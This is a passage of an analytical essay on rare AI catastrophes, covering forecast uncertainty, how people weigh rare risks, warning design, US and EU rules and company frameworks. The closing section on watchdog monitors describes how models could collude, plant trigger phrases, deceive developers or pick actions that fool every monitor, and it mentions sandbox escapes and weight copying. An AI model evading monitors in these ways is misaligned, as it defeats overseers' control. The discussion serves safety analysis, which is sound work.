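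The formula is safer to apply to a calculated figure, such as the one in a billion from the event tree, than to a forecast. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and their surprise at the mathematics result makes some misunderstanding of AI plausible. If there were a 1 percent chance that they had badly misunderstood it, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction by 2030 in that case, the formula would give a total of about 11 in a million. But this correction could count the same doubt twice, because a forecaster's personal probability should already include the chance of being wrong.

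Doubt about the reasoning affects very high estimates too. Suppose someone presents an argument that AI has a 99 percent chance of causing human extinction. If there is a 20 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 percent chance of extinction if it is, then

$$\Pr(\text{extinction}) = 0.99 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 0.80$$

If an estimated chance of extinction falls from 99 to 80 percent, it is still very high, but the chance of avoiding extinction has risen from 1 to 20 percent. People who are almost certain of disaster therefore need reasoning as reliable as people who are almost certain of safety do.

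A small chance of a flaw changes a moderate estimate proportionally less than a very small one. But a chain of guesses about technology decades away is more likely to be flawed than a physics calculation. If Carlsmith's 14 percent estimate had an even chance of resting on a serious mistake, and the risk in that case were 2 percent, the combined estimate would be about 8 percent. If the risk in that case were 30 percent, the combined estimate would be about 22 percent. Doubt can therefore raise or lower a moderate estimate, whereas it would almost always raise a one-in-a-billion estimate.

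Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, and setting up a red team to argue that the danger is real and a blue team to assess it objectively. They also suggest checking whether the same reasoning correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters. The 2026 survey allows a limited check of this kind, because the experts' medians imply roughly a 31 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage by 2035. A single outcome would be weak evidence of the panel's accuracy, so a useful check would need many forecasts of smaller events.

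## How people perceive and respond to warnings of unlikely disasters

A forecast of a catastrophe can reduce harm only if someone acts on it. Whether people act depends partly on whether they learned about the danger from a number, such as an expert's forecast, or from their own experience. People who rely on experience have usually never seen a rare event happen.

### Reading about a rare event and sampling one

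Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared these two ways of learning in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They asked 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, to choose between pairs of options, with each point worth two cents. Half of the students read a description of each option, such as "a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points". The others saw only two buttons, one for each option. Each press showed one random result from that option, and the students could press as often as they liked before making the choice that counted.

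| Option with a rare outcome | Alternative | Chose it after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 (so a 20% chance of nothing) | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice in the first row is the most like a disaster. On average, the risky option loses 3.2 points, slightly more than the certain loss. Most students who read about the danger avoided it, while most who learned about it by sampling took the risk. The two groups differed in the same direction on the other two pairs in the experiment, although one of those differences could be due to chance.

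Students who read the descriptions chose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was. Prospect theory, an influential psychological account of risky choice, predicts this overweighting. Students who sampled the options underweighted the rare outcome. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

Part of the explanation is that people sample very little. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times for each pair, and 78 percent of the samples contained the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. For the 10 percent chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw that outcome.

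Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap may help explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A doctor who has given that vaccine to 1,000 children has about a 93 percent chance of never having seen such a seizure. Like the doctor, people who use a chatbot every day can judge its risks from experience, while readers of a catastrophe forecast rely on a description, as the parent does.

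### How much of the gap comes from small samples

Any students who never saw the rare outcome could ignore it without misjudging anything. According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar made this argument in 2006 and attributed the gap to sampling error. Barron and Ursino reply that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain.

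The results from Haifa allow a rough check. The first row below averages the choices of students who read the descriptions. The other two rows group the sampling students by what they happened to see.

| Share choosing the option with the rare outcome | Rare outcome is good | Rare outcome is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Read a description | 62% | 36% |
| Sampled, and saw it at least as often as expected | 58% | 50% |
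| Sampled, and saw it less often than expected | 23% | 92% |

Students whose samples contained enough rare outcomes chose much more like the students who read descriptions, so small samples seem to explain most of the gap. But the middle row includes students who saw the rare outcome too often, which should have made them give it extra weight and could hide some underweighting. Hertwig and colleagues considered a second cause, that people give more weight to the results they saw most recently.

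Telling people the true frequency of a disaster should correct errors that come from small samples, but experience can also override a description that people have already read. In experiments where people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first but switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. A warning about AI could lose its effect in the same way after months of uneventful use.

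That last step is an inference, because the rarest outcome in the Haifa experiment had a probability of 2.5 percent and the stakes were less than a dollar. The results don't show whether someone who reads of a 1 in a million chance of disaster gives it too much weight or treats it as zero.

### A black swan in a world that doesn't change

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of how misjudgments like these can lead to surprising disasters, or black swans. Lee and colleagues propose that a black swan can arise even in an unchanging environment, if people misjudge both how bad an event would be and how likely it is. Many researchers assume that black swans arise because the environment changes.

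One model describes this misjudgment with two distortion functions. The function $u$ converts a real gain or loss into a perceived one. Small losses feel larger than they are, but each further increase in a loss adds less to the perceived loss. The function $w$ converts a real probability into a perceived one. The two probabilities are equal at 0, at 1 and at some crossing point $b$ in between. For losses, people underestimate probabilities below $b$ and overestimate those above it.

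Let $r$ be the result of an event, which is negative for a loss, and let $F(r)$ be the probability of a result at least that bad. In a simplified form, the event is a black swan if

$$u(r) - r > C \qquad\text{and}\qquad w(F(r)) = 0 \ \text{ although } \ 0 < F(r) < \varepsilon$$

Under the first condition, people underestimate the loss by more than a large amount $C$. Under the second, they treat the event as impossible although its probability is small but nonzero, below $\varepsilon$. Like Taleb's definition, this one depends on who is judging, but it quantifies that person's error.

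In an invented example, a grid operator saves \$2,000 a day compared with manual control by letting an AI system run the grid, but the system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing a \$50 million blackout. The operator thinks a blackout would cost only \$10 million and treats any probability below 1 in 1,000 as zero.

| What the operator gets wrong | Apparent value of AI control per day |
|---|---|
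| Nothing | \$2,000 − \$5,000 = −\$3,000 |
| Only the size of the loss | \$2,000 − \$1,000 = +\$1,000 |
| Only the probability | +\$2,000 |
| Both | +\$2,000 |

The operator wrongly chooses AI control every day, although nothing about the grid has changed. Correcting only one of the two errors wouldn't change the decision, so a warning that gave only the probability or only the damage would fail here.

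### What the proofs establish

Lee and colleagues prove several results about an agent who makes the best decisions for the world as the agent perceives it. They say that distortions in the agent's perception never change the best choice when there is only one step or only two possible states of the world. With three states and two steps, they show that distorted probabilities can lead to a different choice even if the agent perceives every reward correctly.

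Lee and colleagues attribute the two-state result to $w$ preserving the order of probabilities, so the more likely outcome still looks more likely. This is enough for the agent to choose correctly if the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. But the grid has only two states, working and blacked out, and the operator still chooses wrongly because AI control also brings a separate saving. Lee and colleagues also conclude that the problem grows as the environment becomes more complex, but one larger case in which the choice can go wrong doesn't establish that trend.

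Another theorem concerns learning. As an agent collects more data, its estimate of a plan's value converges, but on the perceived value rather than the real one. Under certain conditions, the gap between the two is at least a constant multiple of

$$\frac{\big[(R_{\max}-R_{bs})\,\varepsilon_{\min} - R_{bs}\,\varepsilon\big]\,(R_{\max}-R_{bs})\,C}{R_{\max}^2}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, $R_{bs}$ is the smallest loss that people underestimate by more than $C$, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the lowest probability of any of these black swans. Since $\varepsilon_{\min}$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$, the expression is positive only if $R_{bs}$ is less than half of $R_{\max}$. The theorem is therefore informative only when people misjudge more than half of the range of possible losses. In those cases, it supports the idea that more data won't help someone who keeps misreading the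 data in the same way.

A final theorem gives the number of steps after which the agent will probably have encountered a black swan. The printed formula gives fewer steps for a higher probability, which can't be right. By the rule of three, the grid operator would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a blackout.

All of these results take the distortion functions as given. But students in the Haifa experiment gave the same 10 percent chance of a loss too much or too little weight depending on how they learned about it, which suggests that no single $w$ describes people. Lee and colleagues' own insurance example points to the same difficulty. They expect most people to pay 15 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is 10. Since $u$ makes large losses feel relatively smaller, anyone who buys the policy must treat the 1 percent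 chance as more than 1.5 percent. That fits their definition of $w$ only if the crossing point is below 1 percent, so that people overweight a 1 percent chance of loss and underweight much rarer ones.

The paper's main real-world case is the 2008 bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Lee and colleagues argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed in the final 72 hours. But a bank needs its lenders' confidence, so a change in their perception also changes the bank's environment. The grid fits the hypothesis better because it works the same way whatever the operator believes about it.

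### When most warnings are false alarms

People also learn about warnings from experience. Suppose that 1 alert in 50 precedes a real attack. An operator who has received 15 alerts has about a 74 percent chance of having seen only false alarms. An operator who then behaves like the students who pressed buttons will pay too little attention to the next alert. NASA seems to have made the same mistake when it grew more accepting of foam strikes after dozens of shuttle flights had ended safely.

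Ignoring alerts can also be reasonable. Suppose the operator thinks it equally likely that the alarm system is useless and that it works, and that a fraction $s$ of the alerts from a working system are real. After $n$ false alarms, the probability that the system works is

$$\frac{(1-s)^n}{(1-s)^n + 1}$$

How much false alarms damage a warning system's credibility depends on how many the operator expects. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the system works. If the operator expects 1 in 10 alerts from a working system to be real, 50 false alarms reduce that probability to about 0.5 percent. If the operator expects 1 in 1,000 to be real, it falls only to about 49 percent. Whoever issues warnings should therefore say in advance how many will probably be false alarms.

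This doesn't reduce the cost of responding to each alert, and it works only if the stated rate is roughly right. A company could defend a useless alarm by claiming that it never expected more than one alert in a million to be real.

### Words, numbers and colored grids

Warnings often use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. A survey at a Harvard event about AI risk used both in its lowest answer option, "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). That option covers both 4 percent and one in a million, although the first is 40,000 times the second. AI experts' median forecast of 3 percent for human extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would both have fallen into this category, so the survey would not have shown their disagreement.

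Organizations lose information in a similar way when they use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The risk analyst Tony Cox published a well-known critique of these grids in 2008. In an invented example of how they can mislead, each risk gets 1 to 3 points for likelihood and 1 to 3 for severity, and its priority is the product of the two.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Priority | Expected deaths a year |
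|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% yearly chance of 20 deaths | Possible (1–10%): 2 | Serious (10–1,000 deaths): 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths | Rare (under 1%): 1 | Extreme (over 1,000 deaths): 3 | 3 | 100 |
| 1 in a million yearly chance of 2,000 deaths | Rare (under 1%): 1 | Extreme (over 1,000 deaths): 3 | 3 | 0.002 |

The grid ranks the first risk above the second, although the second has 250 times as many expected deaths. It also ranks the last two as equal, although they differ by a factor of 50,000. Rare catastrophes are especially prone to these errors because the grid gives all likelihoods below its lowest threshold the same score, and does the same for all severities above its highest threshold. Finer categories would reduce the errors, but an organization that can place a risk accurately in a fine category could write down the estimate instead.

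A numerical estimate can mislead people more than a vague word like "rare", because a figure such as "0.003 percent" looks like a measurement even if someone guessed it. Numerical estimates therefore need a range and a statement of where they came from.

### Experiments with messages about AI catastrophe

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate risks or five about benefits, while a control group read none.

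Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, which is 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range. The control group saw no headlines, so some of this effect could come from reading any news about AI. The question also asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" the problem, which merges the probability of an event with whether it is possible. Hoes and Gilardi recognized this and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later studies.

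The studies found no consistent sign that reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third study found a small difference in the opposite direction that could be due to chance. In that study, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

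The Harvard event tested a much longer message. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and then discussed objections with a moderator and the audience. Before and after, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change because the survey used broad categories and the median moved up by just one category. Fifty-four of the 89 people chose the same category both times.

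The survey is weak evidence about how the public would respond, because the audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and both authors took part in the event. People who had just listened to a speaker may also have felt some pressure to agree. Those with little previous knowledge of the subject changed their answers most, by an average of 12 points, and also gained the most confidence in them. Kestin and Soares interpret the higher confidence as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But an hour of discussion gives a newcomer few ways to check a forecast, and experts who have studied the question for years still disagree by large factors. The newcomers may therefore have been persuaded without becoming better informed.

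### Which messages people prefer

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked for messages that would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. It showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best on average, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers, several of whom work for groups that campaign on AI, conclude that existential risk is an ineffective theme.

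The method can't support that conclusion on its own, because it only compares messages with each other. Some theme has to come last, even if all of them would persuade people. The study didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition or changed their mind. Hoes and Gilardi, however, found that reading about existential risk changed opinions slightly. With only three messages per theme, wording could also affect the ranking, and one unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly to people, which suggests that people may respond better to warnings of a catastrophe when they can picture how it would happen.

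Since the attack on Hugging Face, campaigners have had a real incident to cite. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, reports on focus groups that gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages in July and August. Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the attack before turning to future catastrophes. Focus groups are useful for finding arguments that people understand, but they can't show how many people in the wider public an argument would persuade.

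### Making a distant danger feel close

If people underweight dangers they haven't experienced, one remedy might be to simulate the experience. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. They tested it on two events, cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. The satellite attack is the closer parallel to an AI catastrophe, because few people have experienced anything like it. Some participants used the system to write about the event, others read an expert's story about it, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated.

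| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite attack (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

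An effect of 0.38 standard deviations is moderate. If the answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 61 percent chance that a random person who wrote a personal story would feel closer to the risk than a random person who read the expert's story. The effects were generally larger for people who knew less about the subject. Attitudes to science funding barely changed, so feeling closer to a risk didn't reliably affect what people wanted done about it.

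These experiments didn't test whether people judged the risk more accurately. The disaster happens in every story, so the writer in effect draws a single sample and gets a disaster. People whose everyday experience includes no disasters may need that correction, but it could also make an extremely improbable event feel close. A simulated experience should therefore come with an estimate of how likely the event is.

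### What a useful warning would state

These findings suggest that a warning about a rare AI catastrophe should contain five things. The example is an invented warning to a grid operator.

| Part of the warning | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario and its harm | An AI agent disconnects several major lines at once, and 5 million people lose power for a week. | Partly tested: personal scenarios make other risks feel closer, but nobody measured accuracy |
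| The range of estimates | Estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500 a year. | Inference from the gambles and from the information that words and grids lose |
| The weakness of the evidence | No such blackout has happened. Both estimates assume failure rates that no one has measured. | Inference |
| The precursors being watched | Agents scanning the control network or disabling alerts. About 1 case in 1,000 should lead to an outage. | Inference from the calculation about false alarms |
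| The action each would trigger | After a scan, staff isolate the agent. After a disabled alert, they return the grid to manual control. | Inference from comparing the cost of acting with the possible loss |

The scenario has to include the harm as well as the event, because the operator misjudged both the loss and the probability. But a specific scenario may lead people to prepare only for the version they read about, and adding details makes an event easier to imagine but less probable.

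A range of probability estimates is more useful if the reader knows which probability would justify acting. If a year of manual control costs \$1 million and would prevent a \$10 billion blackout, dividing the cost by the loss gives a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year. The experts' estimates in the example fall on both sides of that threshold, so their disagreement affects the decision and the operator has reason to pay for better evidence. If the lowest estimate were 1 in 5,000, all the estimates would be above the threshold and the operator should act despite the disagreement.

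Admitting that the evidence is weak may make a warning less persuasive. Researchers could measure this trade-off by randomly giving grid operators either a short, alarming message or the full warning, then asking them to state the probability, the reasons for doubting it and what they would do after a disabled alert. A second test several months later, after a series of harmless alerts, would show which group still responded correctly.

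## What laws and company frameworks do about events without a track record

Lawmakers usually write safety rules after accidents, once they know what to prevent. For a rare AI catastrophe, they would have to write the rules before it happened, without an accident record to help them judge how strict to be. AI companies have the same problem when they set limits for themselves.

### Why markets and rules neglect rare catastrophes

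Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues that markets are unlikely to deal with such risks because AI companies don't pay for harm that falls on society at large. For example, if a safeguard costs \$20 million and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would do \$1 trillion of damage, society's expected gain is \$100 million, well above the cost. But a company worth \$10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected gain is only \$1 million, and it would leave the safeguard out if it considered only its finances.

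Regulation could correct this, but Kolt finds that most proposals focus on immediate harms, such as biased lending decisions. He was writing about a draft of the European Union's AI Act, and he also criticized its procedure for updating the list of high-risk uses as too cumbersome for such a fast-changing technology. The final version added duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

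### Kolt's five principles

Kolt proposes five principles for regulating these risks, which he calls "algorithmic preparedness". The first is anticipation, which means trying to prevent large-scale harm. In his hypothetical example, attackers exploit a flaw in AI systems that control aviation infrastructure, killing thousands of people and setting off a war. No payment afterwards could make up for that. But anticipation runs into the Collingridge dilemma: early on, nobody can foresee what a technology will do to society, and by the time people can see it, the technology is hard to change. Kolt's remedy is better information, which governments could get by measuring what the leading models can do, requiring developers to disclose their own audits, and protecting employees who report dangers.

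Diversification means using several kinds of regulation whose failures are unrelated. Chip makers could vet their customers, for example, while developers limit what users can do with a model. Kolt also wants more than one regulator, and suggests that private auditing firms could compete to meet safety goals set by the government. But if AI companies choose their own auditors, competition could make the auditors fail together, because they would all have the same reason to be lenient.

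Scalability means that regulation keeps working as AI systems become more numerous and capable. Human review often doesn't scale. If an AI system makes 10 million decisions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, the operator would need more than 20,000 full-time reviewers. Kolt would rather fund automated audits, although he expects some of them to fail or even backfire.

Experimentation means testing regulations the way scientists test treatments. Kolt's example is a program that pays people to find flaws in high-risk AI systems. Regulators could offer different rewards to randomly chosen groups, then secretly plant flaws and see who finds them. This lets regulators measure results even when there are no catastrophes. But they can only plant flaws they have thought of, so participants who find 90 percent of the planted flaws may find a much smaller share of the others.

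Kolt's last principle, recalibrating risk, is that regulators should give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. He rejects the precautionary principle, which would tightly restrict any potentially dangerous technology, because going without a technology also has drawbacks. He prefers a rule called maximin, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes as "choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome".

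Suppose a licensing rule costs \$1 billion a year and would prevent a \$1 trillion disaster. Judged by expected harm, the rule is worthwhile if the disaster has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Under maximin, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, the rule is worthwhile even if the chance is one in a trillion. For this reason, Kolt follows Sunstein in reserving maximin for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. AI doesn't fit neatly into that category, because experts do give probabilities but disagree by large factors. Maximin also gives no guidance if the worst case is equally bad with or without the rule, for example if the rule could delay an AI system that would have stopped a deadly pandemic.

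### The case for waiting

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks lawmakers should usually leave new technologies alone. He says that people have marveled at inventions from the printing press to ChatGPT, then feared them, then legislated against them. He argues that lawmakers can't gather enough information to write good rules for a technology that is still changing. The largest companies have the most influence over such rules and may use them to keep out competitors. Once an agency has adopted a rule, changing it is so slow that it may stay in force long after it has stopped making sense. General laws about negligence, fraud and contracts already apply to AI, and judges can adapt them case by case.

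Kolt would reply that courts act after someone has been hurt. This works well for common, moderate harms, because each case compensates a victim and other companies learn from it what to avoid. With a catastrophe, courts have no series of smaller cases to learn from, and the company responsible may be unable to pay. Kolt also cites Sunstein's argument that when a loss would be irreversible, regulators should be willing to pay something to keep their options open.

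The history of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. By the exact version of the rule of three, even 20 false alarms in a row would be compatible with a 14 percent chance that the next one is real. Dickinson's examples illustrate overreaction, so they aren't a random sample of new technologies, and one of them, comic books, could never have killed a million people.

His objections are more convincing as advice about which rules to write. A law that prescribes a particular technical safeguard may soon be obsolete, and small companies may be unable to afford the safeguard. Requiring large developers to disclose their plans and report accidents costs less, and the requirement is easier to drop if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

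### How current rules define a catastrophe

American states have mostly taken this less burdensome route. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then convened a working group that helped shape the bill's successor, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

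Other rules are voluntary. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* are the companies' own rules. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so its thresholds may change.

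| Rules | What counts as a catastrophe | Is a probability required? | Are near misses reportable? | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | No numerical definition | Asks for likelihood, sets no limit | No duty to report | Each organization's own tolerance for risk |
| EU code | "Systemic risk", with no death toll | Yes, but words are enough | Some, such as serious security breaches | Risk levels that each developer defines |
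| California and New York | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in property damage | No | Only certain kinds of deception by a model | A reportable incident, or thresholds that each developer defines |
| OpenAI framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Under a separate voluntary policy | A model's dangerous capabilities |

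New York's law at first had a higher threshold of 100 deaths or \$1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). After amendments in 2026, the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

These definitions cover much smaller events than the forecasts do. In the expert surveys, a catastrophe kills more than 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 16 million times the states' threshold. An expert who thinks a catastrophe on that scale is very unlikely might still expect several events that California law would count as catastrophes.

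The states' definition is narrower in other ways. It covers only a "foreseeable and material risk", a phrase that also appears in the amended bill published by the New York State Senate. A black swan, an event nobody foresaw, would seem to fall outside it. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a flaw that killed one person in each of 1,000 hospitals might not count.

SB 53 also limits catastrophic risks to incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. If an AI system running a power grid misread a heat wave and blacked out half a continent, it would have done none of these things, so the blackout would not be a catastrophic risk under this law even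 if it cost far more than \$1 billion.

### Rules without a probability

Neither state defines how likely a risk must be to count as "material". According to Davis Polk, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. In California, this requirement applies to companies with more than \$500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The revenue limit partly addresses Dickinson's concern about small competitors.

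Letting companies choose their own thresholds avoids false precision, but it makes their frameworks hard to compare. One company might treat a 1 in 1,000 chance as material while another ignores anything below 1 in 20.

Under the EU code, developers must estimate both the probability and the severity of a systemic risk, but they can express the result in words, as a score or on a risk matrix. NIST suggests estimating likelihood from evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. That works for a loan-approval system that has been in use for years, but no such evidence exists for a rare catastrophe. NIST recognizes this problem and recommends finding ways to track risks that nobody can yet measure, but it doesn't say how large such a risk may be before a company should stop.

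### Which warnings companies must report

Companies covered by SB 53 must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
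- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that companies must report before anyone has suffered harm. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company would probably have to report a similar attack only if the agents had also deceived their developer in this way. The earlier escapes from the sandbox were the best warnings, but a company would be even less likely to have to report events like those.

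New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours. In both states, the deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's Department of Financial Services will publish an annual report starting in 2028.

That annual report could become the state's first official record of serious AI incidents, but it may not be enough to work out an incident rate. According to Morrison Foerster, a company must report the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. None of these measures how much the models were used, which is needed to calculate a rate. New York could fix this by also asking for the number of queries or agent runs.

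The EU code covers more events that cause no injury. Developers who sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including cases where the model copies its own weights to an outside computer.

### Capability thresholds

Under OpenAI's framework, the required safeguards depend on what a model can do, not on an estimate of how often a catastrophe will happen. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development.

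This is a sensible way to handle a missing accident record, because developers can test capabilities today. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Specialists first list the ways the model or its users could cause one. They then design simpler tasks that anyone causing a catastrophe in those ways would have to be able to do, and train the model to do them. If the model still fails, it probably can't do the harder tasks that a catastrophe would require. The training matters because a model that fails an ordinary test may still have the ability being tested.

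The argument fails if the specialists overlook a route, or if users later build tools that make the model more capable. A capability threshold also doesn't measure exposure, meaning how many people might misuse the model. Suppose a model falls just below a company's threshold for biological weapons, but each would-be attacker who uses it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. With 1,000 such attackers a year, the expected number of successful attacks is one every ten years. With ten times as many attackers, it is one a year, even though the model is no more capable. A company that relies on capability thresholds therefore also needs a rough estimate of exposure.

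If no catastrophe would have happened anyway, the company has delayed a useful product and refused some legitimate requests for nothing. Competition makes this harder to accept. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped the company's pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such exceptions could make companies' safeguards fail together, because when one company relaxes its rules, the others have a reason to relax theirs.

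### Systems that stay safe when a part fails

Testing can't rule out a rare input that makes a model misbehave. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest designing AI systems so that one misbehaving model isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. Engineers have long relied on this property, called fault tolerance. A brake cable might snap so rarely that it never fails in testing, but still fail in some cars once millions have been sold. If each wheel has an independent brake, the driver can still stop.

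An AI developer can, for example, pass an agent's actions through several "watchdog" models, any of which can block a dangerous action. The developer would include this design in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent over the period of use as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

The calculation depends on how often the watchdogs fail together. If $A$ and $B$ are the events that two watchdogs miss the same dangerous action, then

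$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) = \Pr(A \mid B)\,\Pr(B)$$

If the watchdogs are independent, $\Pr(A \mid B)$ is just $\Pr(A)$. But suppose that a fraction $c$ of dangerous actions fool every watchdog, perhaps because the developer trained them all on similar data. If each watchdog independently misses a fraction $m$ of the rest, the chance that $k$ watchdogs all miss a dangerous action is

$$c + (1-c)\,m^k$$

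The table uses invented values of 1 in 100 for $m$ and 1 in 1,000 for $c$.

| Number of watchdogs | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

The shared weakness hardly matters with one watchdog, but with three it makes failure about 1,000 times as likely, and adding more watchdogs barely helps. Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks a year and attempt something dangerous in one task in a million, which makes 1,000 dangerous attempts a year. Three independent watchdogs would miss one of these attempts about every thousand years, while three with the shared weakness would miss about one a year.

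Clymer and colleagues list several causes of shared failures and possible remedies. Training the watchdogs on different data should make their mistakes less alike, and developers can test whether it does. Locking out users after failed attacks makes it harder for them to find an input that defeats every model at once. Careful data filtering and internal security can help prevent anyone from planting a secret trigger phrase. The hardest cause to rule out is a group of models that behave well until they have a good opportunity to misbehave together. Clymer and colleagues think that strong arguments that this won't happen may require major research advances.

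The table may also not apply to an agent that understands the watchdogs' weaknesses. The value of $c$ describes a typical mixture of dangerous actions, but an agent that knows which actions fool every watchdog can choose only those. Its chance of being missed is then close to 1, however many watchdogs there are.

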